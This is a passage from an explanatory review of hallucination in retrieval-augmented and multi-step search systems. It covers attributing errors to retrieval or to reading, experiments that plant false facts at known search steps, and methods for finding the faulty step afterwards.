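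The results also depend on the model. On the medical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash made more errors from failed retrieval than from overriding the evidence, while the other two models showed the reverse. In *Legal RAG Bench*, poor search greatly increased unsupported answers from GPT-5.2 but hardly changed how often Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them.

Even with shared definitions, the main source of errors would depend on the quality of the search. Let u be the share of questions for which the search misses the necessary text. Let h₁ be the hallucination rate when that text is missing, and h₂ the rate when it is present. Then

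share of hallucinations with the text missing = u × h₁ / (u × h₁ + (1 − u) × h₂)

Suppose the model hallucinates on 30% of questions when the text is missing (h₁) and 10% when it is present (h₂). Both values fall within the ranges that Joren and colleagues measured using human labels of whether the context was sufficient. If the search misses the text for 48% of questions, as Text Embedding 3 Large did by the labelled-passage standard, then 73% of hallucinations occur with the text missing. If it misses 14%, as Kanon 2 Embedder did, the share is 33%. With the same answering model, the errors would seem to come mainly from search in the first system and from reading the retrieved text in the second.

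Butler and Butler saw this kind of shift in their results. With the best search, a larger share of the remaining errors came from the answering models.

A better test would label the retrieved text as sufficient or insufficient, using the definition by Joren and colleagues, before looking at the answers. If the text was insufficient, a false answer would be attributed to the search and to the model's failure to abstain. If the text was sufficient, the model either misread it or answered from its training data instead. Asking the same question without any passages would help distinguish these two errors, since a model that had only misread the text would often give a different answer.

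### Planting an error in a multi-step search

Newer systems often search several times, using what they find to decide what to search for next. An early mistake can cause a false answer several steps later, or a later search can correct it. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) studies this by planting errors at known steps and letting the system continue.

One question asks for the president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the birth country of Satyo Husodo. In the original run, the system took three steps:

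1. Search for Husodo's birth country, and find Indonesia.
2. Search for the commission, and find that the other country was East Timor.
3. Search for East Timor's president, and find Francisco Guterres.

The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison", an unrelated name, in the second step's documents and let the system search again from there. The system replied that the documents did not give the president's name.

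Outcomes depended on the step, but across 527 planted errors of this type, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly 66% of the time, repeated the false fact 11% and failed in some other way 22%.

| Step with the false fact | Cases | Correct anyway | Repeated the false fact | Failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 311 | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Second | 168 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
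| Third | 48 | 27% | 17% | 56% |

The last column includes replies like the one about East Timor, which states that information is missing, so it isn't a hallucination rate. Pothuru and colleagues also did not rerun the searches without a planted error, so some of the failures could be normal variation between runs.

A false fact in the third step leaves little opportunity for another search to correct it. But the third-step cases all came from Musique, while the other rows also include HotpotQA, whose questions need fewer steps. Harder questions could therefore explain part of the fall from 70% to 27%.

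Models repeated the false fact in 15% of cases where it replaced the answer and in 7% of cases where it replaced a fact that only linked one search to the next. They repeated none of the 74 false facts that replaced less important details. Among cases with a later search query, the false fact appeared in a later query only 6% of the time.

These rates are much lower than those in *MisleadQA*, where a false passage alone changed three quarters of correct answers. The studies differed in many ways, including the models and the multiple-choice format. Recovery was probably easier here because the researchers altered only the copy of the document that the system had just read, so a second search could return the true version. A false page on the real web would still be false when the system retrieved it again.

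Pothuru and colleagues also planted more obvious faults, such as empty results, irrelevant documents, outdated evidence and false claims added to the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 still correctly answered 82–84% of the Musique questions and 96–98% of the HotpotQA questions that it had originally answered correctly.

### Finding the faulty step afterwards

Because Pothuru and colleagues knew where each error was, they could test methods for locating it in the failed runs. In the first method, another model reads the record of the run and identifies the earliest step that went wrong. In the second, a program repairs one step at a time, leaves the later steps unchanged, and attributes the error to the first step whose repair produces the right answer. The third also repairs one step at a time, but reruns all the later searches.

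All three methods received the correct answer, which an operator would not normally have. The table shows how often they identified the exact step with the altered fact.

| Method | Error in step one | Error in step two |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads the record | 43% | 49% |
| Repair one step, keep later steps | 88% | 59% |
| Repair one step, rerun later steps | 92% | 14% |

The third method does badly on the second step because it tries the first step first, and rerunning everything after that step also replaces the altered document in the second. The answer improves, so the method wrongly identifies the first step as the source of the error. The second method avoids this, but it can fail when the results of searches made after the false fact no longer contain what the model needs. On the second step, its advantage over the model reading the record was not statistically significant.

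When the planted faults were of the more obvious kind, the model reading the record found the exact step only 25–43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three steps. A fourth method nearly always selected the first step as the faulty one, because it looked for the earliest step whose documents did not contain the final answer, and the first search in a chain often doesn't need to return that answer.

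In the East Timor example, the second step caused the error, and only the method that kept the later steps unchanged identified it. The model reading the record pointed to the third step, and the method that reran later searches pointed to the first.
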